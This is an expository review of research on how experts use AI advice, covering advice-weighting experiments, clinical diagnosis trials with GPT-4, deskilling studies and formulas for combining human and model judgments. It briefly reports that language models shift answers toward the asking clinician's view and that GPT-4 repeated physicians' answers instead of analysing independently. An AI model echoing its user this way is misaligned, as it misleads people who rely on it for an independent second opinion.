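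Double-counting could be a greater danger with language models, which are trained on the same textbooks physicians learn from and can also shift their answers toward the view of the clinician asking. If a model's answer only repeats the clinician's opinion, it adds little evidence, even when it sounds confident.

### The surest people moved the most

A single weight may be too simple. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the hidden workings of the adviser), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 members of an online panel. Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An image classifier then labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a probability or a reason, and participants could revise their estimate.

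The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing its advice and 66.2% after, which closed less than a third of the gap between them and the AI.

The researchers told half the participants how often the AI was right for people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). From these rates, one can estimate what Bayes' rule recommends and compare it with what participants did.

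| Belief that the person is over 21 | Advice | Average belief afterwards | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under | 78% | 91% |

People who were nearly certain changed their estimates a lot when the AI contradicted them, while those who were unsure hardly changed theirs. Bayes' rule implies the opposite. An opinion close to 50% rests on little evidence, so decent advice should shift it a lot.

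The large moves are more reasonable than they look, because the last column is calculated as if people's first beliefs were well calibrated. Someone who says 2.5% but is often wrong should be more willing to change their mind. The small moves are harder to defend, because a person at 45% has almost no opinion and the AI was right three times out of four.

Kovach and colleagues also tested a formula like the one Agarwal and colleagues used. It predicted people's revisions less accurately than two rules designed for advice from an opaque source. The difference may be because the radiologists saw probabilities, while these participants saw only a verdict. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that 0.26 holds wherever experts use AI.

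### Why do people hold back?

One common explanation is that people are too confident in their first impression. The weights people gave to advice in these experiments fit this, and Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts. In the mammography study, wrong suggestions also misled experienced radiologists somewhat less. Both findings could arise because experts give all advice less weight, which would lead them to reject more advice, good and bad, without being any better at telling the two apart.

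But confidence can't fully explain the problem, since Kovach's participants changed their answers least when they were unsure. The problem also occurs when people have no earlier answer to defend. In one part of the radiology experiment, each radiologist saw each patient only once, so those who had the AI's prediction had it from the start. It didn't help them on average either.

Another explanation is that physicians use a chatbot as a search engine and so never get its assessment of the case. Some may have done this in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. Small obstacles can also keep people from seeing a model's advice. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code, the share fell to 25%, partly because many tried and failed, and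 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it.

This explanation doesn't work when the advice is already on the screen. The dermatology physicians received finished answers and still ignored 61 good ones. In the NOHARM trial, physicians who did ask GPT-5.4 questions left out many of its appropriate suggestions.

Liability is a third possibility. A physician who overrules a colleague's concern and turns out to be wrong may have to answer for it, so perhaps physicians let advice raise their suspicions but not lower them. Agarwal and colleagues tested this and found that radiologists did revise downward, on average, when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. The test covers only this form of the explanation, and the cases were old, so nobody could be sued. Kovach's participants had no liability and still held back. Liability could matter more in a real clinic, and the *International AI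 Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the things that seem to affect automation bias. It could make physicians more or less likely to follow the model, since they might fear being blamed for following a bad suggestion or for ignoring a good one.

The last explanation is that people never learn how reliable the model is. The dermatology physicians, for example, got no feedback. Telling people the model's accuracy doesn't seem to be enough. Kovach and colleagues told some participants that the AI was about 76% accurate. These participants revised their beliefs much as the others did, and afterwards they estimated its accuracy at 68% on average. The radiologists saw the AI's test results and 50 sample predictions before they began, and only 16% of those who answered a later survey thought it was inaccurate.

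An expert can't tell from a model's average performance which cases it gets wrong. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that recognizing those cases is a separate skill from checking or correcting the AI's output. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can leave those to it and concentrate on the rest. To learn which ones it reads well, she would need to find out the right answer for many cases of each condition. Liu and Sinchaisri gave feedback after every round in the first two parts of their experiment, but each label appeared alone only twice, which is far too few times to learn from.

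People also need to know how good they are. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin's re-analysis of their data, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who gained.

This explanation fits more of the results than the other three because it can account for both kinds of error. People who don't know when the model fails will ignore some good advice and accept some bad. But the evidence for it is indirect, because none of these experiments compared experts who got months of feedback on a model with experts who got none.

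Better models may make it harder to learn when to follow them. Cachon points out that when an AI is nearly always right, careful checking rarely finds an error, so people put less effort into it. If each check takes five minutes and the model is wrong once in 5 cases, a reviewer finds an error about every 25 minutes. If it is wrong once in 50, finding one takes her more than four hours. She will have fewer chances to over-rely on the better model, but she may accept a larger share of its errors.

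## Which ways of working with the model help more?

Experts who struggle to tell good advice from bad may do better if they get the advice in a different form or at a different time. An employer can change the form and timing without a better model or better staff.

### Who should answer first?

In December 2024 and January 2025, Everett and colleagues randomly assigned their 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to one of two workflows. An ordinary chat window had barely helped the physicians in the team's 2024 trial. For the new one they wrote detailed instructions that turned GPT-4 into a colleague with a fixed routine. In the physician-first version, each case went through four steps:

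1. The physician answers alone, using conventional resources such as Google or UpToDate.
2. GPT-4 gets the case and the physician's answers, and gives its own independent analysis.
3. GPT-4 lists where the two agree and disagree, and comments briefly on each diagnosis.
4. The physician can ask questions, and then keeps or changes her answers.

In the model-first version, the physician pasted in the case and read GPT-4's analysis before writing anything. She could then ask for the comparison.

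Having the physician answer alone is meant to stop her from anchoring on GPT-4's answer, or starting from it and adjusting too little. GPT-4's analysis should be independent because she would learn nothing if it only repeated her own view. The list of disagreements makes it harder for her to skim past a diagnosis she hadn't considered, and the discussion gives her a chance to catch errors. One physician noticed that GPT-4 had said a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever.

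| | Physician first | Model first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43 | 27 |
| Average score | 82% | 85% |
| Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Physicians who never went beyond the required input | 33% | 11% |

GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The 75% for conventional resources comes from the physician-first group's initial answers, because no separate group worked without GPT-4. Physicians without a model had scored 74% on the same vignettes in 2024, so this group probably put close to full effort into its initial answers.

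After adjustment for cases and physicians, the model-first group scored 3.0 points higher, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher. The order could still matter, because the researchers planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. By a rough calculation, they would have needed about five times as many physicians to detect a true gap of 3 reliably. The interval does make it unlikely that physicians score much higher on this rubric when they answer before consulting the model, an advantage that someone worried about anchoring might have expected.

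The rubric gave only 4 of its 19 points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. On those, the model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the paper, reports comparing these parts of the score with a test that treats every case as independent, although each physician answered about four. One physician's answers tend to resemble each other, so an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and might include zero.

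The two groups also differed in more than who answered first. When physicians went first, GPT-4 tended to repeat their answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, and in 10% of cases it failed to show the comparison. The physician-first group therefore tested a weaker version of the intended design. A system could prevent the repetition by sending GPT-4 the case alone and adding the physician's answers only after it had replied.

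The trial also can't show whether the list of disagreements helped, because every group that used the customised GPT-4 had access to the list. The model-first group didn't have to use the list and still scored at least as well, which weakly suggests that it isn't essential.

Everett and colleagues credit the tailored workflow with the improvement over 2024. A better model can't be the reason, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But experience with AI may also have contributed, since 32% of the earlier participants were using generative AI for the first time, while only 8% of the later ones had never used it. By a rough calculation, physicians using the model-first workflow scored between 0 and 16 points higher than with the 2024 chat window, and those using the physician-first workflow scored between 2 points lower and 11 points higher. The workflow probably helped, but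 a trial that randomly assigned physicians to it or to an ordinary chat window would be much better evidence.

Other research is mixed on whether experts should form their own judgment before seeing the model's. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites work on older diagnostic software, in which suggestions helped physicians who hadn't yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Both findings are consistent with the kidney trial, in which specialists who had already answered ignored about half of the suggestions that would have corrected them.

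On the other hand, those specialists almost never gave up a right answer. Writing an answer down first may make people more likely to keep it, whether it is right or wrong. That would hurt their accuracy more when the model is usually right and protect it when the model is often wrong. The average scores in Everett and colleagues' trial can't show this trade-off, because GPT-4 did well on those vignettes.

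### Does seeing the reasoning help people check it?

The radiology trial varied only the form of the model's answer. In the trial, 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, each diagnosed 20 cases from a scan and a short description. One group worked without the model. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a plain diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had generated these answers in advance and did not correct them.

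| Form of the answer | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no model (95% interval) | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

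The ranges show how agreement varied with whether the explanation was right as well as the diagnosis.

Step-by-step reasoning clearly beat having no model. It also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, neither lead over the other formats was significant at the 5% level.

The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but this may be true only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the list accepted most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of it. The researchers suspect that five named options look like a complete set, so people stop thinking of others. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong answers whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning agreed more often when GPT-4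 was right, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it had to spell out its reasoning.

Radiologists' agreement rates also count against the idea that they were checking the steps. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking, the faulty steps should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis, although those who recognised the disease on the scan had no reason to change their minds.

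The reasoning seems to have worked mainly by persuading people to accept GPT-4's answers. This helped because GPT-4 was right four times out of five. Persuasion alone should also have raised agreement with wrong answers, and it didn't, so people may have done some checking. It is hard to be sure, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases when it gave its reasoning and five when it gave only a diagnosis, and these weren't all the same cases.

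To remove differences in GPT-4's accuracy, the researchers also looked only at cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every form. The published percentages imply that there were just 8 such cases, and the scores are so high that GPT-4 must have been right on all of them. Radiologists got 77.6% of these right with no model, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, so the reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. This comparison can't show whether reasoning helps people catch errors, because there were no wrong diagnoses to catch. In an analysis of all 20 cases that adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning still did better than both other forms.

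Lists did better in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which 28 physicians diagnosed five cases in three steps. Their scores rose once they saw the model's candidate diagnoses, but didn't improve significantly in the next step. Consultant haematologists scored well above physicians just out of training before the model's help, but the groups no longer differed significantly afterwards. Physicians who haven't thought of a rare disease may get most of the benefit from seeing its name.

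Some people resist good advice however it is presented. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested different kinds of explanation with 95 people who judged whether a tutor had praised a student correctly. People with no tutoring experience tended to follow the model and improved. Experienced tutors often overrode its correct suggestions, so they gained less than they could have. Withholding the answer to make people think may not solve this either, since Ming's question-asking assistant did little for people inclined to copy.

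The radiologists rated the three forms about equally helpful, although their results differed by form. In Everett and colleagues' trial, at least 95% of physicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work. A hospital would learn very little about which design helps more by asking its staff which one they like.

### Does training explain the large effect in Pakistan?

The trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* is the usual evidence for training. Access to GPT-4o raised physicians' scores by 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) without clearly changing the time they took per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians who had access to it (5.5 to 17.5), so access closed about 70% of the gap between unassisted physicians and the model. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the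 trial, all the physicians had first completed 20 hours of training, including in how to recognise the model's mistakes.

Everyone took the course, so measuring its effect would require four groups: course and model, course only, model only, and neither. If access to the model raised scores more among people who took the course, that would mean the training helped them use the model.

The low starting score (42.6% without a model) explains the large gain at least as well. American physicians scored about 75% unaided on a similar rubric, which leaves no room for a gain of 27.5 points. Students have also shown large gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood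 vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

Still, people who have taken a course probably differ from the physicians in the first trials, many of whom were new to chatbots. They know to give the model the whole case and may be quicker to ask a follow-up question. Anyone willing to spend 20 hours on a course is also likely to be keen on the technology, and so may take more of its advice, good and bad. The same research group later found that physicians with this training still did much worse when the model's recommendations contained planted errors.

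Experience with language models matters less when the physician doesn't have to write a prompt. In the kidney trial, which gave participants ready-made suggestions, about 40% had never used a language model. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between these participants and regular users, though the trial was too small to rule one out.

None of these medical trials randomised the training. The consulting experiment did, and consultants trained to prompt GPT-4 did no better, and possibly worse, on the misleading case than those without the training. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also randomised training, among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. It compared lessons on the features of Microsoft's Copilot with lessons on treating it as a "thought partner", but it measured only document quality and self-reports, not whether people's judgments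 were right.

A warning attached to each answer might do more than a course, which can only teach people to be careful in general. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) took this approach in a further randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. According to the registration, as Syfrah reproduces it, the model's recommendation comes with the model's usual accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in that case. Telling people a model's average accuracy has done little in other experiments. The colour could help more, but only if the model is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Otherwise, a reassuring colour on a wrong answer could make things worse.

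### What one session can't show

Most of these trials lasted about an hour. A physician who sees six cases and never learns the answers can't find out where the model is weak, and an hour is too short for her to lose a skill she has had for twenty years. Both could happen over months of use, and the first could improve her results while the second worsened them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose trials that would separate these changes. Suppose a hospital compares four groups of physicians in the sixth month of a trial (the numbers are invented):

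| Access to the model | Right answers in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| For the first time this month | 70% |
| Every month so far | 66% |
| Every month until this one | 57% |

The *immediate effect* compares first-time users with people who have never had the model, a gain of 10 points. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users, a loss of 4. Together they give the *total effect*:

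total = immediate + habituation = 10 − 4 = 6

The *skilling effect* is the difference in performance between people who have just lost the model and people who never had it. Here it is −3, so the physicians have become slightly worse on their own. A one-session trial would measure only the 10 points.

If the model hurts people's judgment at first and helps later, they could practise on old cases before using it on patients. If the benefit shrinks over time, they may have begun to accept or ignore everything the model suggests. Researchers can't always tell which from the scores alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well.

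Wang and Baiocchi's design assigns some people to have the model throughout and some never to have it. The rest start or stop using it at different times, in random order. A trial with 12 monthly periods would need 24 groups. Only some of them contribute to the estimate of the total effect at any one time, so the trial needs more people than a simple comparison of users and non-users. The mathematics also assumes a tool that recommends a single decision and never changes, whereas language models give open-ended answers and companies replace them every few months. Wang and Baiocchi argue that the same concepts still apply, but a physician who has spent half a year learning one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

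### Do people lose skill?

The best evidence so far on whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. These systems are image detectors, so this is weak evidence about what happens to diagnostic reasoning when a language model does part of it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, one study found that after doctors had used AI routinely, the share of examinations without AI in which they detected adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results before and after the AI was introduced, so a change in the patients or the workload could also have caused the fall.

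Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
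| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. When they worked without it afterward, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before, so their own skill had not measurably changed. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

The fall in the earlier study amounts to 27% lower odds of finding an adenoma. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval for the change in odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. An equally large loss is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible, though the two studies counted different things. The experienced doctors also got no benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining practice, which could have hidden a loss, and three of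 the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was gone. The order of the phases was not randomized.

The two studies together don't settle the question, even for colonoscopy. A physician who asks a language model for a diagnosis may do less of the thinking herself than one who still searches the bowel wall, so the risk could be greater with language models. But a language model could also teach physicians by explaining its answers, which software that only draws a box around a polyp can't do.

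### Choosing a workflow today

A team that must decide now how to use a model can be fairly confident in giving it the full case and having it return a finished analysis without waiting for a well-phrased question. Physicians have benefited in several trials of this approach, though no trial has compared it directly with an empty chat window.

Keeping the expert's opinion out of the model's first prompt is also sensible. The evidence that GPT-4 echoes physicians comes from only 58 cases, and newer models may do it less, but the precaution takes almost no effort. Only one trial, with 20 cases, supports asking for a diagnosis with reasoning rather than a bare list, so a team should treat that as a provisional default.

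It is less clear whether experts should see the model's answer before or after giving their own. Showing the model's answer first looks slightly better when the model is clearly stronger than the people using it. Where the model makes frequent or dangerous mistakes, having experts write down their own answer first is a reasonable safeguard, though nobody has shown in a direct comparison that it works. It also lets the team compare the expert's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision, and count how often people rejected good advice or accepted bad advice, provided the right answers are eventually known.

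The case for training is weaker than it appears from the Pakistani result. Most hospitals couldn't train everyone in the same week, so they could choose at random who goes first and compare the trained staff with those still waiting.

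## When do a human and a model together beat both?

In all of these workflows, the expert reads the model's answer and decides what to do with it. An organisation could also collect the two answers separately and combine them with a fixed rule, such as averaging. A fixed rule is easier to analyse than an expert's decision, and simple algebra shows when the combined answer should beat both the expert's and the model's.

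### How much weight does the weaker judge deserve?

Suppose a person and a model both estimate how many patients a hospital will admit each week, and neither is too high or too low on average. The standard deviation of their errors is s_h for the person and s_m for the model, and a smaller one means a better judge. The correlation between their errors is r. If r is 0, knowing the person's error doesn't help us predict the model's, and if r is 1, their errors always rise and fall together.

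A rule that gives the person's estimate a weight of w and the model's a weight of 1 − w has an error with this variance:

w² × s_h² + (1 − w)² × s_m² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × s_h × s_m

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (s_m² − r × s_h × s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2 × r × s_h × s_m)

The bottom of this fraction is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless they always make the same error. The person therefore gets a positive weight only if the top is positive too, which requires

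s_m / s_h > r

If the person's error is 1, the model's is 0.7 and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the best weight on the person is (0.49 − 0.21) / (1 + 0.49 − 0.42), or about 0.26. The combined error is then about 0.65. The table compares this with other cases.

| Model's error (the person's is 1) | Correlation | Best weight on the person | Error at the best weight | Error of a plain average |
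|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The formula gives −0.19 in the second row, which would mean moving the model's estimate slightly away from the person's. That would help only if someone knew the correlation very precisely, so the table uses zero.

A person who is less accurate than the model improves its estimates only if the two make different errors, and the improvement shrinks as the model gets better. In the third row, the person is as accurate and as independent of the model as in the first, but adding their judgment lowers the model's error by only 2%. Taking a plain average is riskier, because when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the average beats the model alone only if the model's error is at least 0.69 times the person's.

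Combining forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites a 1985 paper on this problem by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, *Limits for the precision and value of information from dependent sources*. If the errors of equally good forecasters all correlate at 0.5, averaging thousands of their forecasts is no more accurate than averaging two forecasts of the same quality whose errors are independent.

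### Do physicians and models miss different cases?

The largest test in medicine comes from Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on written cases. Physicians, more than half of them residents, had submitted 40,762 answers, each with one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses on the same cases. They then merged the lists:

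1. Software matched each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer.
2. Each diagnosis scored 1 divided by its place on the list, so 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on.
3. The software multiplied that score by the weight of whoever gave the answer. It learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had answered only a few cases.
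4. The diagnosis with the highest total went to the top of the merged list.

In a hypothetical case of a hot, swollen knee, two physicians each have a weight of 1 and the model has a weight of 1.2.

| Diagnosis | Physician A | Physician B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic arthritis | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Pseudogout | – | – | 1st: 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gout | 1st: 1 | – | – | 1.0 |
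| Lyme disease | – | 1st: 1 | – | 1.0 |

Nobody put septic arthritis first, but it ranks first overall because everybody listed it. If it is the right answer, the group has corrected three different wrong first choices.

In the real data, four of the five models did better than the average physician. Adding one physician's list still improved every model, and one physician with one model did better than either alone. This synergy comes from a rule rather than from a person using a model. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, generally helped a little. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

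In the published results, physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models did so in 34% to 54%. When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, compared with 51% overall, so cases that are hard for models tend to be hard for physicians too. By a rough calculation, the correlation between a physician's misses and a model's is about 0.3. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the result to errors that cancel out, which is a bit strong for a correlation of 0.3. But the physicians and models were close enough in skill that, with a correlation that low, combining them could still improve accuracy a lot.

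Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer than a physician and a model were, so adding a physician could help in ways that adding another model couldn't.

The gains in a hospital would probably be smaller. Zöller and colleagues call their gains an upper bound, since the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value and leave out routine ones. Physicians could also stop after one diagnosis, while the models always gave five, so physicians may have missed some diagnoses only because they listed fewer. The models are also old. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was 40 points ahead of unaided specialists, and with a gap that wide, adding one physician's list would probably help much less.

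### The same correlation with a smaller gap

A forecasting test shows that a high correlation doesn't always rule out a gain. *AIA Forecaster* blended its system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, which themselves combine people's judgments. It used regression to find the weights that gave the best Brier score, and scored each question with weights learned from the other questions.

| Questions | Model alone | Market alone | Weight on the model | Blend |
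|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 on politics, economics and technology | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |

In the first row, the model was less accurate than the market, but the blend gave it a third of the weight and beat both. If we use the square root of each Brier score as the size of the errors, the published figures imply an error correlation of about 0.8. The correlation was as high in the invented example where the person added nothing, but here the market's error was 94% as large as the model's, so the two were nearly equal in skill.

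In the second row, the blend did worse than the model alone. With only 76 questions, the weights are very uncertain (the model's could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1). A simpler explanation is that the model's forecasts already reflected the market price, so blending it in again added little information. The model scored 0.075 with the price in its prompt and 0.085 without it.

The professional forecasters and bots on Metaculus are now about equally accurate, so averaging their forecasts should beat both unless they make identical errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would reduce the typical error by about 5%. In the teams that failed in the Kickstarter tournament, by contrast, the investor was much less accurate than the best model, and their rankings overlapped heavily.

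### A second person to break ties

Averaging works for numbers and ranked lists. For yes-or-no decisions, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (by Julian Berger and colleagues) proposes a rule that needs no weights:

1. A person and a machine decide independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, and that answer is final.

If each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability m, and nobody's errors are related, the tree is right with probability

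p × m + p² × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × m × p

If each person is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and the machine 80% of the time (m = 0.8), the tree is right about 83% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168), slightly more often than the machine. With m = 0.9, the tree is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the machine. This is because the tree overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it, and two such people who agree with each other are right 84% of the time (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)). Overruling a machine that is right more often than that reduces accuracy.

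The researchers tested the rule on recorded answers from six existing datasets and compared it with a majority vote among three people.

| Task | People | Machine | Tree's gain over the majority (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | Deepfake detector | 7.9 |
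| Criminal rearrest | 400 online workers | Formula using age and prior offences | 2.3 |
| Geopolitics, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 111 online workers | Time-series model | 10.4 |
| Geopolitics, ForecastBench | 500 members of the public | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the majority vote, so it is a good replacement for a human panel. But in all six sets it was less accurate than the machine alone, even for rearrests, where the machine was only slightly better than the people.

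Part of the reason is that agreement between two people is less reliable when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measures this loss. Individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting raised that to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if people's errors had been independent. In five of the six datasets used to test the tree, people's answers were also more closely correlated with each other than with the machine's, so the second person was less of a check on the first than the formula assumes.

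### Should the expert do the merging?

An expert who sees the model's answer also combines it with her own judgment, but in her head. In principle she could beat any fixed rule for combining them, because she can give the model more weight in some cases than in others. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with people who got the AI's advice, using ten datasets with about 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake reviews. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

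The two approaches differed most when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the advice ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Independent tiebreaker is right | 71% | 47% |

People with advice mostly stuck to their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. A tiebreaker has no first answer to stick to. Using one gains about 8 points on the cases where the AI is right (0.21 × 37) and loses about 4 on the cases where it is wrong (0.13 × 33).

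This comparison favors the tree, which uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the person with advice works alone. The table also suggests that the tree does better mainly because its decisions match the AI's more often. Overall, the tiebreakers and the AI were each right in about 62% of disagreements. On these averages, an employer who always accepted the AI's answer would have done about as well without paying for a second opinion. The tree's advantage over that policy is that a person has always approved the final decision, which the law or a patient may require.

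The tree also doesn't make up for people being bad at the task. In the hotel-review data, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the tiebreaker was nearly guessing at random. When the AI explained its answers, the tree did better than people with advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all from the hotel-review data.

The choice of tiebreaker matters a lot. Berger and colleagues found that, compared with receiving AI advice, the weakest third of decision-makers did 17 points better in a tree with a high performer as tiebreaker and about a point worse in one with a low performer. A hospital with one senior specialist could therefore save her time for cases where a junior colleague and the AI disagree.

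Models can also be poor at combining human forecasts with their own. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human forecasters. They then showed each model the human crowd's median forecast, told it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and let it revise its own forecast. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than either model's revised forecasts. In medicine, *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and co-authors in which physicians' input likewise improved models' diagnoses.

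The forecasting result comes from only 31 questions and two models from 2023, so it doesn't prove that a current model would do worse than an average. A newer model might be better at judging when to defer. Still, the finding is consistent with the results for people, who don't reliably give a second opinion the right weight either.

### Letting confidence set the weight

A rule for combining judgments can adjust to individual cases if it uses each judge's confidence. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this on predictions of neuroscience results. Human experts and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 had to identify a study's real abstract when shown it alongside one with altered findings. The experts rated their own confidence. For the models, the researchers measured confidence by how much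 more predictable one abstract was than the other, based on the text the model had learned from.

The researchers' rule counts each answer as a vote for one version, multiplied by the judge's confidence. They used a regression to set how much each judge's votes should count. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers ignored confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. Confidence was useful on this task because both the experts and the models were right more often when they were more confident. On a second task, recognising objects in blurred pictures, using confidence made no difference to mixed teams, and adding a person helped with or without it.

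The researchers deliberately chose models that were only slightly better than people and test cases on which the gap was small. They say that a vastly superior model could leave people with nothing to add, and that this may become more common as models improve. The study therefore shows that an expert slightly weaker than the model can help, but it does not establish how much weaker the expert can be and still help.

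### What a rule can't do

Suppose the credit analyst hears that a firm has just lost its biggest customer, and she puts the chance of default at 80%. The model's estimate, based on last year's accounts, is 10%. A rule that gives her estimate a weight of 0.26 produces a forecast of about 28%, which makes too little of the most important fact in the case. That weight is right for her ordinary opinions, but not for one based on news the model doesn't have.

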